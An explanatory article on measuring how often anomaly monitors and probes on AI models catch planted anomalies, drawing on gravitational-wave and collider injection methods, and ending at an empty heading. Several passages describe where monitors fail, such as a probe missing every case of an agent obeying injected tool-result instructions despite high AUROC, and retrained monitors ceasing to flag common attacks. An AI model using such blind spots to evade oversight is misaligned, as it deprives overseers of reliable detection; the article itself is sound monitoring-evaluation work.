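# Measuring how often AI anomaly monitors catch planted anomalies

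## What is a planted-anomaly test, and what does it measure?

An anomaly monitor is a program that runs alongside an AI model, scores each input (or the model's internal response to it) by how unusual it looks, and raises an alarm when the score passes a set limit. It is meant to find misuse or malfunction that nobody described in advance. A planted-anomaly test measures how often the monitor succeeds. The tester puts artificial anomalies of a known kind into ordinary data, runs the monitor on the combined data, and counts how many anomalies set off the alarm.

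A planted-anomaly test is needed because an operator can count a monitor's alarms but not its misses. Staff can review the record of each alarm, but a missed anomaly sits unmarked among millions of ordinary requests. To find it, someone would have to read them all or use a second monitor, which would have misses too. In a planted-anomaly test, the tester knows how many anomalies were added and can count how many of them the monitor missed.

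### A monitor and its error rates

Suppose an online shop uses a language model to answer its customers. The *background* is the ordinary traffic, mostly questions about parcels and refunds. The model computes thousands of numbers, called *activations*, for each word or piece of a word in a message such as "where is my parcel?" A monitor can read both the text and the activations.

An *anomaly detector* learns from normal data alone. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, built several for language models. One computes the mean and spread of the activations over a set of trusted examples, then scores each new input by its Mahalanobis distance from that mean, which gives more weight to directions where the trusted examples vary little. In the shop, such a detector might give a high score to a request consisting of a page of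 encoded characters, even though its training data contained no encoded text.

A *supervised probe* is a classifier trained on labelled examples to detect one property from a model's activations. The shop could train one on requests for malware and harmless requests. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to recognise prompts that seek help with cyber attacks, and their findings informed the probes that Google DeepMind now runs in user-facing versions of Gemini. Planting matters more for anomaly detectors, because their builders have no labelled positives to keep back for testing, as someone training a probe does.

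Both kinds of monitor give each item a numerical *score*, such as 2.1 for the parcel question and 9.4 for the encoded page. The monitor raises an alarm when a score is above the *threshold*, so with a threshold of 7 it flags only the encoded page. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of background items that score above the threshold. If 1 in 100 ordinary customer requests scores above 7, the false-alarm rate is 1%. The *detection rate* is the share of anomalies of a stated kind that score above the same threshold. If 150 of 200 encoded pages score above 7, the detection rate is 75%. Other fields call this recall, sensitivity, efficiency or the true positive rate. Lowering the threshold never lowers either rate, and a monitor that flags every item has a detection rate of 100%, so a detection rate is nearly useless without its false-alarm rate.

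Both rates also need an *alarm unit*, the item for which one alarm is counted. The shop could use either a message or a whole conversation as the unit, and the choice makes a large difference to the rates. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) considers a monitor that has ten independent chances to raise a false alarm during a task, each with a 5% probability. The monitor would raise at least one false alarm on about 40% of harmless tasks.

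Published results often use a different measure, the *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the probability that a random anomaly scores higher than a random background item, with ties counting half. If the shop repeatedly draws one encoded page and one parcel question at random, and the page scores higher 95% of the time, the AUROC is 0.95. The AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, so it can be high even when the monitor misses every anomaly at the threshold in use. Suppose every encoded page scores higher than 95% of ordinary requests and lower than the remaining 5%. The AUROC is 0.95, but at a threshold that flags 1% of ordinary requests, the monitor catches none of the encoded pages.

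Something close to this happened in one of Gao's experiments. The monitor read the activations of an agent, a language model that operates software tools, just after the agent had received a tool result containing an attacker's instructions. It had to predict whether the agent would carry them out. The AUROC was 0.922, but at a threshold fixed beforehand for 5% false alarms, the monitor caught none of the 38 cases, each a group of ten attempts, in which the agent obeyed at least once. The sample is small (Gao had required 40 such cases in advance and labels the test as lacking support), and the AUROC was calculated on single attempts rather than groups. Even so, nobody could have predicted from the AUROC alone that the monitor would miss every case at that threshold.

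### The test in five steps

1. Freeze the detector. Training ends, and from here on nobody changes the weights, the layer that supplies the activations or the formula for the score. Otherwise the test may describe a different monitor from the one in service.
2. Set the threshold on clean background. The tester scores a set of requests believed to hold no anomalies, decides what false-alarm rate the operator can afford, and picks the score that only this share of them exceeds.
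3. Plant known anomalies in fresh background, meaning requests that played no part in the training or in the choice of threshold. The tester records the kind of each anomaly, its strength, and its *insertion point*, the stage of the data path at which it went in.
4. Run the full procedure. Whatever stands between a raw request and an alarm in service, such as the shortening of long inputs or the pooling of scores over a conversation, has to run in the test as well.
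5. Count the alarms on planted items and divide by the number planted.

The design comes from the physical sciences. *Model-Agnostic Signal Discovery with Machine Learning* (Amram, Letizia and Kuusela, 2026) reviews searches for particles that no theory has specified, and calls for two checks before anyone trusts a result. The method should not raise false alarms too often on background alone, and it should find example signals that are inserted at various realistic strengths and carried through the whole analysis.

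Step 2 is slightly circular because nobody can be certain that the clean background is clean. This matters little when anomalies are rare. If 1 in 10,000 requests is anomalous, a set of 10,000 contains about one. It matters more if the traffic changes between setting the threshold and using it. In Gao's agent experiment, thresholds intended to produce 10% false alarms produced between 18.7% and 20.0% on the test data for two of the monitors. It therefore helps to run some fresh background with nothing planted in it and report the actual false-alarm rate.

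### The result is a conditional probability

What the five steps estimate is this:

detection rate = P(score > *t* | anomaly of kind *k* and strength *s*, planted in background drawn from *B*)

The bar means "given", so the formula gives the chance that the score exceeds the threshold *t* when everything to the right of the bar holds. A claim such as "the monitor catches 75%" is incomplete without the values of all four letters.

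The detection rate depends on the kind of anomaly, *k*, which is the easiest variable to forget. A detector that reacts to encoded text may miss a polite request in plain English for another customer's address. For encoded text, the strength *s* could be the share of the request that is encoded. At zero strength there is no anomaly, so the detection rate equals the false-alarm rate. The *efficiency curve* plots the detection rate against *s*.

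One of Gao's monitors for high-stakes inputs detected 64% of them at the threshold set for 5% false alarms and 74% at the threshold set for 10%. The detection rate depends just as much on the background. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts generalise badly to long ones, so the detection rate for the same attack can differ between a two-line message and a long document. Similarly, encoded text is unusual among the shop's refund questions but would be ordinary in a programming assistant's traffic.

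Physicists have written detection probabilities in this form for years. Essick, Coughlin and colleagues (2025), in *Compact Binary Coalescence Sensitivity Estimates with Injection Campaigns*, describe the version used by the LIGO, Virgo and KAGRA observatories, which detect gravitational waves from colliding black holes and neutron stars. Their detection probability is conditional on the signal's properties, such as the two objects' masses, and they average it over real detector noise by spreading simulated signals across the whole observing period. In the first part of the latest run, they inserted 3,974,400 simulated signals and recovered 476,415, at a threshold that noise alone passes about once a year. They recovered 12% of the signals they inserted, but 0.11% of the 433 million waveforms they generated for the campaign, so either percentage means very little unless the population is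 also given.

Physicists call a planted signal an *injection*. This measuring technique is unrelated to prompt injection, which is an attack, although a tester may choose to plant prompt injections as the anomalies. OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, an entry in a widely used list of software security risks, defines prompt injection as user prompts that change a language model's behaviour or output in unintended ways.

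### What a detection rate of 75% leaves open

In the shop example, the tester scores 10,000 clean requests and sets the threshold so that 100 of them, or 1%, exceed it. The tester then runs 200 planted anomalies through the same procedure, and 150 raise an alarm. The detection rate is 150/200, or 75%, subject to the sampling error of a 200-anomaly sample.

The share of alarms that are genuine depends on how many anomalies the tester plants, so it can't be used to infer anything about the shop's customers. In this test, with 200 planted anomalies, the two sets together produced 250 alarms, of which 150 (60%) were genuine. With 20 planted anomalies, the same monitor would produce 115 alarms, of which 15 (13%) would be genuine.

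The share of alarms that are real depends on the *prevalence*, the share of all traffic that is anomalous. With prevalence *p*, detection rate *d* and false-alarm rate *f*, Bayes' theorem gives

share of alarms that are real = *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

For a million requests, with *d* at 75% and *f* at 1%, the formula works out as follows.

| | Real anomalies at 1 in 100 | Real anomalies at 1 in 10,000 |
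|---|---|---|
| Real anomalies | 10,000 | 100 |
| Caught | 7,500 | 75 |
| Missed | 2,500 | 25 |
| False alarms | 9,900 | 9,999 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 43% | 0.7% |

Both columns describe the same monitor, but staff who open an alarm find an anomaly nearly half the time in the first column and about once in 134 alarms in the second. The table assumes that the monitor catches real anomalies as often as planted ones, which needs separate evidence. In the second column, perfect detection would raise the share of alarms that point to real anomalies only from 0.7% to 1.0%. Cutting false alarms tenfold would raise it to 7%, if detection could stay at 75%.

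Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made this argument about monitors for computer break-ins. He imagined a site that produces a million log records a day, with two intrusions that touch ten records each. If a detector caught every intrusive record and flagged only 1 in 100,000 harmless ones, a third of its alarms would still be false. The detection rate and the false-alarm rate can be measured on known cases, but Axelsson had to assume the number of intrusions.

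The same arithmetic applies to two recent language-model benchmarks, both of which take their prevalence figures from outside the test. *HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark for tools that check citations, puts the share of bad references in real papers at between 1% and 5%. At 2%, about 24 of every 25 entries that GPT-5.1 flags are false alarms. Detection and false-alarm rates do not depend on prevalence, so ranking tools by the ratio of the two gives the same order at any prevalence. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), which tests whether models can predict harmful behaviour before it happens, reports precision at a prevalence of 8%, which is the rate of malicious user queries, used as the closest available stand-in for the rate of harmful model behaviour.

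The shop also can't tell from the 75% catch rate how many real anomalies there are. Subtracting the expected false alarms from the total doesn't solve this when anomalies are rare, because false alarms make up too much of the total. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) shows that at a prevalence of 0.1%, a false-positive rate of only 0.1% makes roughly half of all positives false. The problem is worse for the shop. A million requests with no anomalies would produce about 10,000 alarms, and a million with 100 anomalies would produce about 10,074. That difference is smaller than the chance variation in the total, which is about 100 either way. The shop could instead have staff read all 10,074 alarms, find the 75 real ones and divide by 0.75 to get the right answer of 100, but this works only if the monitor catches real anomalies at the same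 rate as planted ones.

### Single and collective anomalies

So far each anomaly has been a single odd item, but the test has to change for a *collective anomaly*. *Challenges in anomaly and change point detection* (2022) follows a standard classification that defines this as a group that is anomalous as a whole even if each member is normal on its own. In particle physics, Amram and colleagues describe it as a small bump on a smoothly falling curve. Every event in the bump lies where background events also occur, and only their excess number is anomalous.

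Anomalies of this sort occur in the traffic to deployed language models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes campaigns in which competitors used fraudulent accounts to collect answers from its model Claude and train their own models on them. A typical prompt asked Claude to act as an expert data analyst and give well-reasoned insights. Any customer might send that prompt, but Anthropic took it as evidence of an attack because variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times through hundreds of coordinated accounts.

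A monitor that scores one request at a time can't detect this kind of anomaly. If 10,000 such prompts score like ordinary traffic, a 1% threshold produces about 100 alarms, the same as for 10,000 ordinary requests. Planting a single prompt wouldn't test detection of the group, so the tester has to plant the whole group, and strength now means the group's share of the traffic. The alarm unit becomes a batch, such as a day of requests, and the false-alarm rate becomes the share of clean days that raise an alarm. Each artificial day, with or without a planted group, is one *pseudo-experiment*, a complete dataset that goes through the entire detection procedure and yields a single yes or no. Planting 200 prompts in one day therefore counts as one trial, whereas planting 200 separate odd requests in a per-request test would count as 200.

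## How do astronomers measure the events their searches miss?

Planting anomalies is easier for gravitational-wave astronomers than for the operator of an AI monitor, because the astronomers' anomalies are mostly single events whose shape general relativity predicts. When two black holes spiral together and merge, they send out ripples in space that theorists can compute from the pair's masses, spins and distance. The LIGO, Virgo and KAGRA observatories detect only the strongest ripples. Their latest catalogue, *GWTC-5.0* (2026), lists 390 candidates but lacks the mergers that were too far away, faced the wrong way or happened while the detectors were off. To estimate how many mergers they missed, the astronomers plant simulated ones in their data.

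### The campaign for the fourth observing run

A campaign starts from a declared population, a written probability distribution from which astronomers randomly draw simulated mergers. For the run that lasted from May 2023 to November 2025, Essick and colleagues let the heavier object have any mass from 1 to 1,000 times that of the Sun. They kept the distribution close to what earlier runs had found, but gave it broad tails to cover outliers too. They also stored the probability density of drawing each simulated merger, which is needed later.

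About 99% of the mergers drawn for the first part of the run had an expected signal-to-noise ratio below 5, about half of what a detection usually requires. Essick and colleagues counted these as missed without inserting them, which saved a lot of computing.

They added the other signals to the detector recordings at a rate of about one every six seconds. Planting signals this densely can change how many the searches detect, because the searches estimate the noise level from the same data. The search teams asked for at least 24 seconds between signals, so Essick and colleagues divided the signals among four separate streams, each with one signal every 24 seconds.

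The same four search programs that build the catalogue then processed every stream. Three compare the data with a large bank of predicted waveforms, while the fourth looks for bursts of energy that appear in several detectors together. Each program gives its candidates a false-alarm rate, an estimate of how often noise alone would produce a candidate ranked at least as high. A planted merger counts as recovered if any program finds it with a false-alarm rate below one per year.

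These recordings also contain real mergers, so Essick and colleagues discarded every candidate within a quarter of a second of one, then matched each remaining candidate to the planted signal nearest in time. Their simulator also produced an absurd spike about once in 30 million waveforms, with apparent signal-to-noise ratios as high as 10⁶⁴. That meant about ten such spikes in a campaign of this size, so they switched off the computational shortcut that caused them.

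*Normalizing Flow Emulator for Gravitational Wave Detection Probability* (Gassert, Magaña Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) reports that the second part of the run recovered about as many planted signals as the first, so the two parts together supply roughly a million.

### From a count of detections to a rate of mergers

The *sensitive time-volume* is the amount of space and time a search effectively covers. Each region of space counts in proportion to the share of planted mergers the search recovers there.

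Astronomers measure these volumes in cubic gigaparsecs (Gpc³). One Gpc³ is a cube about 3.3 billion light-years on a side. Suppose a search recovers every planted merger in the nearest 1 Gpc³, 30% of those in the next 5 Gpc³, and none beyond. Its sensitive volume is 1 + 0.3 × 5 = 2.5 Gpc³. If the search runs for two years, its sensitive time-volume is 5 Gpc³ years. If it detects 100 real mergers, the estimated rate is 100/5 = 20 mergers per Gpc³ per year. At that rate, 240 mergers took place in the inner 6 Gpc³ during the two years, so the search missed 140 of them. Astronomers can make this estimate using only the real detections and the recovery rates for planted mergers.

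The full calculation replaces the two zones with an integral over redshift, *z*, which serves as a measure of distance:

sensitive volume = ∫ P(detected | *z*) × (d*V*/d*z*) × 1/(1 + *z*) d*z*

Here d*V*/d*z* is the volume of space per unit of redshift, and P(detected | *z*) is an average over the masses, spins and orientations in the population. The factor 1/(1 + *z*) accounts for the expansion of the universe, which stretches the time between distant events, so fewer of their signals reach Earth each year. If the merger rate is the same everywhere, it equals the number of detections divided by the product of the sensitive volume and the length of the run.

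The length of the run is measured in calendar time, including the hours when the detectors were off. Planted signals fall at all hours, and the searches miss those that fall when the detectors are off, so the recovery rate already accounts for the downtime. Multiplying by observing hours alone would count the downtime twice and overestimate the merger rate.

The astronomers' companion paper on the merger population, also called *GWTC-5.0* (2026), analyses 267 mergers. It estimates that pairs of black holes merge at a rate of 27.5 to 49.4 per Gpc³ per year at a redshift of 0.2. About ten of the candidates that pass its selection threshold are probably noise.

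The published analysis is more complicated than one division because the catalogue over-represents heavy pairs of black holes, which produce stronger signals. If both black holes are twice as heavy, the merger is visible about 1.8 times as far away, in a volume nearly six times as large (for nearby mergers, and ignoring differences in detector noise between frequencies). The analysts therefore have to fit the merger rate and the make-up of the population together, and for each make-up they try, they need the detection rate that such a population would have. A fit may try many thousands of make-ups, so planting a new set of signals for each would be impractical.

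### Reusing one campaign for another population

The way out is to reweight the signals already planted. Let θ stand for the properties of a merger, *p*(θ) for the density from which the tester drew the planted signals, and *q*(θ) for the density of some other population. The detection rate for the other population is

*D*(*q*) = ∫ *q*(θ) P(detected | θ) dθ

Multiplying and dividing by *p*(θ) changes nothing:

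*D*(*q*) = ∫ *p*(θ) × [*q*(θ)/*p*(θ)] × P(detected | θ) dθ

This is now an average over the population that the tester planted, so the planted signals can estimate it. Each one gets a weight *w* = *q*(θ)/*p*(θ), and

*D*(*q*) ≈ (sum of *w* over the recovered signals) / *N*

where *N* is the number of signals drawn, including those discarded as hopeless. Calculating *w* takes the density *p*(θ) for each signal, and this is why the campaign stores it.

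Suppose a tester plants 1,000 signals, 900 from light pairs and 100 from heavy ones. The search recovers 90 of the light signals (10%) and 60 of the heavy ones (60%), so the plain detection rate is 15%. To find the rate for a population that is half light and half heavy, the tester gives each light signal a weight of 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56 and each heavy one a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5. The weights of the recovered signals add up to 50 + 300 = 350. Dividing by the 1,000 planted signals gives a detection rate of 35%, which matches the average of 10% and 60%.

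The reweighted estimate is less precise than the number of recovered signals suggests, because 60 heavy signals now supply most of the sum. Gassert and colleagues give the usual measure of this loss, the *effective sample size*:

*N*eff = (sum of *w*)² / (sum of *w*²)

with both sums over the recovered signals. With equal weights it equals the number recovered. In the example it is 350²/1,528, or about 80, so the 150 recovered signals are worth about 80 equally weighted ones.

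The loss can be much worse in practice because real population models have many dimensions. Essick and colleagues planned for an effective sample size of only about 1% of the number of planted signals recovered. A stable fit needs an effective sample at least four times the size of the catalogue. They expected at most 612 mergers by the end of the run, so the minimum was 2,448. They aimed for 10,000 to be safe, which at 1% meant recovering a million planted signals.

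Reweighting works least well for narrow populations, because if *q* has a sharp peak, only the few planted signals under it carry much weight. For a single source with exact properties, Essick and colleagues advise against using a broad campaign at all. Gassert and colleagues partly address the problem by training a neural network to learn the distribution of recovered signals, then using Bayes' theorem to turn it into a detection probability for any set of properties. This method can be more precise than reweighting for populations with sharp features, but it sometimes gives probabilities above 1, which they set to 1.

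No such method can correct for a campaign that left out part of the population. Suppose the tester had planted 1,000 light signals and no heavy ones in the same search, which recovers 100 of them. For the half-and-half population each light signal has a weight of 0.5, so the estimated detection rate is 50/1,000, or 5%, when the true rate is 35%. The estimate is too low because the heavy half adds nothing to the sum, as if the search could never detect heavy signals. The effective sample size doesn't reveal the problem, since at 100 it is higher than before.

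Essick and colleagues call this a silent truncation error. They warn that the campaign for the third observing run contained no signals that combined a mass below twice the Sun's with a spin above 0.4 (on a scale from 0 to 1), and that the combined data set for all runs still has that gap. One check does catch the error in the example. The weights should average 1 over all planted signals, recovered or missed, and here they average 0.5. But the check can expose a gap in the planted set only if the analyst has included the missing kind of signal in *q*, so it can't reveal a kind that nobody thought of.

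### When the shape of the signal is unknown

Some gravitational waves may come from sources that theorists can't model well, such as exploding stars. In *All-sky search for short gravitational-wave bursts*, Abac, Abouelfettouh and colleagues (2025) looked for short signals of any shape that appeared consistently in both LIGO detectors. Their problem is closer to that of an AI anomaly monitor, because they had no declared population of real targets to plant. They instead planted made-up waveforms from three families: simple pulses, oscillations that swell and fade (sine-Gaussians), and short bursts of random noise within a limited frequency band.

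Before planting anything, the astronomers had to set a detection threshold, and they wanted only one false alarm per 100 years. They had just 126 days of usable data, which might contain real signals, so they measured the false alarm rate by shifting one detector's recording in time relative to the other's. A real wave reaches both detectors almost together, so any apparent match after the shift must be an accident. Because the same recordings can be shifted many times, one of their search programs produced about 500 years of artificial background from every nine days or so of data. This method requires two detectors with independent noise.

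Abac and colleagues then planted each waveform at nine strengths, each √3 times the one before. The strongest signal was therefore 81 times as strong as the weakest, and recovery rose from almost none to almost all over that range. They fitted a smooth curve, called the efficiency curve, through the nine recovery rates for each waveform. To compare waveforms, they used the strength at which the search recovers half of the planted signals. Selected values for one of their search programs follow, in units of 10⁻²² per square root of hertz. Lower values mean a more sensitive search.

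| Planted waveform | Strength for 50% recovery, fourth run (first part) | Same, third run |
|---|---|---|
| Pulse, 0.1 milliseconds | 1.9 | 12.6 |
| Pulse, 2.5 milliseconds | 1.7 | 16.7 |
| Short oscillation at 70 Hz | 1.4 | 2.9 |
| Long oscillation at 235 Hz | 0.9 | 2.0 |
| Short oscillation at 3,067 Hz | 4.3 | 9.8 |
| Noise burst around 250 Hz | 0.6 | 1.0 |

Within the fourth run, the strength needed for 50% recovery varies by a factor of seven from one waveform to another, largely because the detectors are noisier at some frequencies than at others. The search also became seven to ten times as sensitive to pulses but about twice as sensitive to the other waveforms, because the detectors produced fewer of the brief glitches that resemble pulses and the software got better at rejecting them. A single sensitivity figure for "unknown signals" would have hidden these differences.

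The choice of families also tests whether a learned detector can find shapes that were absent from its training. The search uses machine-learning classifiers to separate signals from noise, and planted noise bursts were their only training examples of signals. The search still found the pulses and oscillations at comparable strengths. All three families are invented, so Abac and colleagues also planted more realistic waveforms from seven simulations of collapsing stars. For some of these waveforms, the search could have detected a collapse anywhere in the Milky Way.

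The search found no new signal, and the efficiency curve gives that null result a meaning. Imagine identical sources scattered evenly through space. The strength of a signal, *h*, falls in proportion to distance, so each value of *h* corresponds to one distance, and the volume of space per unit of strength grows as 1/*h*⁴. The sensitive volume is therefore proportional to

∫ *ε*(*h*) / *h*⁴ d*h*

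where *ε*(*h*) is the efficiency curve. Weak signals count heavily because they come from far away, where there is more space, so two searches with the same 50% point can have different sensitive volumes if one of them recovers more of the faint signals.

If the expected number of detections were 2.3, the chance of seeing none would be e⁻²·³, or 10%. Abac and colleagues can therefore rule out, with 90% confidence, any rate that would have produced more than 2.3 detections on average. For one type of source, which emits a long oscillation at 70 Hz and turns one solar mass into gravitational waves, the upper limit is 0.43 events per Gpc³ per year. The third run gave a weaker limit of 1.08, although it was about twice as long. Both limits hold only for sources with that waveform and energy.

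### What makes the estimates credible

These estimates depend on real background noise. Essick and colleagues planted signals evenly around the clock, yet the number recovered varied over the day by 20% or more. Recovery was best in the middle of the North American night, probably because human activity near the detectors adds noise by day. It also varied over the week because of maintenance on Tuesdays. Simulated noise with the same properties all year would contain neither pattern. Formulas based on such noise can come close to the results of a real campaign, but finding the threshold to use in them still requires real injections.

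Planted signals also have to be added early in the data processing. NASA's Kepler telescope searched for planets by looking for transits, the slight dips in a star's brightness when a planet passes in front of it. Its software adds up the pixels that belong to each star and corrects the total for instrument drift before looking for dips. In *Measuring Transit Signal Recovery in the Kepler Pipeline*, Christiansen and colleagues planted simulated transits in the pixels, so the simulated dips went through those early steps too.

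Suppose a planet dims its star by 100 parts per million, and the drift correction removes a fifth of that dip along with the drift. The remaining dip is 80 parts per million, so a search that detects only dips of 90 or more would miss the planet. If a tester planted the same dip after the correction, the search would receive the full 100 parts per million and detect it. The test would accurately measure the last stage of the software but overstate how well the whole system, from telescope to search, detects planets.

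Even the gravitational-wave campaign skips one stage, the calibration that converts the detectors' raw output into a measurement of the stretching of space. Essick and colleagues plant their signals as though the calibration were perfect, and they checked the effect of this assumption separately. Calibration errors in the third run typically changed the detectors' response by 1% or less, and a 1% change in the detection threshold alters the detection rate by about 2.5%. They judged that small enough to ignore. Someone who has to plant anomalies late in a monitoring pipeline can also estimate the effect of skipping the earlier stages, provided there is an independent measurement of what those stages do.

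Planted signals must go through the same search procedure as real ones, because different programs can give the same signal very different false-alarm rates. For one real candidate from April 2024, one search program gave a rate of 0.078 per year and another gave 350 per year. The candidate is in the catalogue because it only had to qualify in one program, so a campaign that ran only the second program would count signals like it as missed. The population analysis leaves out mergers that independent groups have found in the same data with their own software because, although they may well be real, the measured recovery rate does not apply to them.

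Human judgement is harder to include in the measurement. People vet the stronger candidates after the searches finish, but a planted signal counts as recovered as soon as it passes the threshold. This difference had no effect in the second part of the run, because every candidate with a false-alarm rate below one per year passed vetting. Where analysts do reject candidates, measuring their errors requires planting signals secretly, so that the analysts can't tell them from real events.

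Finally, the result holds only for the population that the astronomers assumed. Every planted black-hole pair moves on a nearly circular orbit, and the astronomers assume the same of real pairs in their population analysis. Some researchers claim that a few real signals came from pairs on elongated orbits, though others dispute this. If such pairs are common and the searches find them less often than circular ones, the published merger rate is too low, and planting more circular pairs would not reveal the error.

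## How is the test run on a detector that was learned without a target?

Physicists searching for new particles often don't know what signal to expect, because theory allows far more kinds of particle than anyone could search for one by one. Some of them now train anomaly detectors and examine whatever the detectors flag, as the builders of AI monitors do.

Amram and colleagues use two searches at the Large Hadron Collider as case studies, the CMS experiment's *Model-agnostic search for dijet resonances with anomalous jet substructure in proton-proton collisions* (2024) and the ATLAS experiment's *Weakly supervised anomaly detection for resonant new physics* (2025). Both look for an unknown heavy particle that decays into two lighter ones, each of which turns into a *jet*, a narrow spray of ordinary particles. Physicists use the two jets to calculate the mass of whatever produced them. A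 new particle would be a collective anomaly, appearing as a bump at its own mass on the smoothly falling curve from ordinary collisions.

The bump may be too small to see. But the new particle's jets may have an unusual internal structure, such as three or six dense cores (*prongs*) where an ordinary jet has one. A detector that throws out ordinary-looking jets can therefore make the bump visible.

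Suppose a range of masses contains 100,000 background events and 300 from a new particle. The background count varies by chance by about √100,000, or 316, so the excess is 0.95 standard deviations (0.95σ), too small to notice. If a detector selects 1% of the background and 40% of the signal, it leaves 1,000 background events, which vary by about 32, and 120 signal events, so the excess is 3.8σ. In general, a selection multiplies the significance of the excess by *d*/√*f*, where *d* is the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate. Chance alone produces an excess of at least 3σ about once in 740 tries and one of at least 5σ, the usual standard for a discovery, about once in 3.5 million.

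### Checking for false bumps

The background-only check, one of the two that Amram and colleagues ask for, is unusually important here because a learned detector can create a bump out of ordinary events. Heavy pairs of jets are rare, so a detector trained on ordinary events tends to give them high scores, and selecting the highest scores then distorts the mass curve. In a companion paper, *Machine-learning techniques for model-independent searches in dijet final states* (2025), the CMS analysts explain that they correct for this by letting the threshold vary with mass, so that the detector selects the most unusual 10% of events at every mass. An AI monitor whose scores rise with prompt length might need a similar correction.

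Testers can run the check on simulated collisions, which they know contain no new particle, but this can miss problems that appear in real data. Simulators reproduce the strong nuclear force, which creates most jets, only imperfectly, and a detector may react to a quirk of the real instrument that the simulation lacks. The CMS simulation was also equivalent to only about a fifth of the real data, so a test on it could miss a bias that shows up only in a larger sample.

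The number of simulated events matters as well as their realism. Physicists often weight simulated events to get the right mixture of processes. But 10,000 events with a weight of 0.01, which count as 100 events, contain less statistical noise than 100 real events, so a detector may learn from them more easily. The CMS analysts therefore drew unweighted events in the proportions expected in nature.

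Real collisions avoid these problems if the tester can find some that should contain no signal. Both experiments used pairs of jets separated more widely along the beam direction than a heavy particle's jets usually are. Data from such a *control region* reflect the faults of the real instrument. However, its events differ somewhat from those in the search, and there are too few of them to repeat the check many times. Nobody can be sure that the region contains no signal, either, because a new particle that decays into three jets could appear there, and a detector designed to flag anything unusual might flag it.

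The ATLAS analysts added a third kind of background, which they call Down-Up-Sampling. They trained a generative model on a small random fraction of the search data and used it to produce ten artificial datasets. The fraction should contain too few events from any new particle for the model to learn their pattern, so the artificial data should be pure background with much of the fine detail of real data.

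They then ran the whole search in eight overlapping mass regions on three backgrounds: simulation, a control region and the artificial data. A region passed if the median excess and the spread of the excesses were both below 1σ on each background. Seven regions passed, and ATLAS dropped the lowest one, which failed, from the search. According to Amram and colleagues, the artificial data exposed the bias at low masses, which the other two checks had not fully shown. The ATLAS analysts attribute the bias to a correlation between the total mass and the masses of the individual jets. This correlation differs between low and high masses, which makes the background harder to predict. Even in the regions that passed, the analysts used the artificial data to estimate small remaining biases, at most 0.5σ, and subtracted them from any excess in the real data.

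In the lowest region that passed all three checks, the real data still contained fewer events than predicted, by nearly 3σ with one of the two ATLAS methods and 2.5σ with the other. None of the test backgrounds had shown such a deficit. Chance may explain it, since the search made 84 overlapping comparisons.

Artificial background can also make a search look better than it is. Generative models tend to smooth out details and produce too few extreme events. If the search uses a generative model to predict the background, as one of the ATLAS methods does, that model and the one that made the artificial background may share these faults, and their outputs may match each other more closely than either matches real data. Amram and colleagues suggest giving the two models very different architectures.

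All of these checks assume that the instrument is working as expected. Tong, Harris and Grosso (2026), in *Covariant Contrastive Learning for Uncertainty-Aware Anomaly Detection*, simulated collisions with slightly wrong jet energies, as a small calibration error would produce. After a neural network compressed each event to four numbers, a large but plausible error changed the distribution of those numbers in much the same way as a genuine signal making up 1% of the events. An anomaly test that ignored such errors raised false alarms. Tong and colleagues built the expected errors into the test and confirmed on deliberately shifted backgrounds that the false alarms went away before planting any signals. The operator of an AI monitor could do something similar by repeating the background check on traffic with a different mix of languages or topics.

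### Detectors that learn from the data under test

Planting signals is simplest when the detector is frozen. One of the five CMS methods uses an *autoencoder*, a neural network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. This one compresses 300 numbers, which describe the motion of a jet's 100 leading particles, into 12. The analysts trained it on jets from the control region, so it reconstructs ordinary jets better than strange ones, and a large reconstruction error raises the anomaly score. Its weights don't depend on the search data, so a tester can plant any number of events, run the detector and count the alarms.

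Three of the other CMS methods and both ATLAS methods use *weak supervision*, which trains a classifier on the same data that may contain the signal, without labeling individual events as signal or background. The physicist picks a range of masses and trains the classifier to distinguish the events inside it from a sample that represents ordinary events, usually derived from the masses on either side. If the ordinary events in the two samples are alike, only a signal inside the range can make the samples differ.

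Let λ be the share of events in the chosen range that come from a new particle. For an event with features *x*, let *p*sig(*x*) and *p*bg(*x*) be the probability densities of signal and background. The classifier approximates the ratio of the densities in the two samples:

*R*(*x*) = [(1 − λ) *p*bg(*x*) + λ *p*sig(*x*)] / *p*bg(*x*) = (1 − λ) + λ × *p*sig(*x*)/*p*bg(*x*)

If λ is above zero, *R* increases with *p*sig/*p*bg, which is the best possible score for separating signal from background. The classifier can learn this score without labelled examples. If λ is zero, *R* equals 1 everywhere, and the classifier can learn only accidental differences between the samples.

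With limited data, the change between these two cases is gradual. If the tester plants only a few events, the classifier learns almost nothing about them and catches few. As the number grows, its performance approaches that of a classifier trained on labelled signals. The detection rate therefore depends on the number of planted events, as well as their kind and strength, the background and the threshold.

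The test takes much more computation for such a detector, because every pseudo-experiment needs a new training run. The CMS analysts added signals to the data in various amounts, and each time they retrained the classifiers and repeated the whole search. They split the data into five parts and trained separate classifiers for each part, so that no classifier scored events it had trained on. Each part had four choices of validation data, so each method needed at least 20 training runs in a single mass region. Training is also partly random, so the analysts included an extra uncertainty of up to about 10% in the detection rate.

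The astronomers' reweighting shortcut doesn't work with weak supervision. It requires the probability of recovering each planted signal to be fixed, but here that probability depends on how many other signals the tester planted.

The tester has to plant the events before training the classifiers, as the CMS analysts did to work out which signals their null result ruled out. If a search finds nothing, its classifiers have learned from data with little or no signal, so they would miss most events planted afterwards, and the search would look almost useless. Had the same events been in the data from the start, the classifiers would have learned from them. The real data might already have contained a weak unknown signal that affected the training, but the analysts found that this would not have seriously distorted their limits.

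An AI monitor that its operator retrains on recent traffic has a similar dependence, though the effect can be the opposite. An autoencoder gets better at reconstructing patterns that appear often in its training traffic, so the monitor may stop flagging an attack that is common there. The operator therefore has to repeat the test after each retraining.

### The floor, the ceiling and the CMS results

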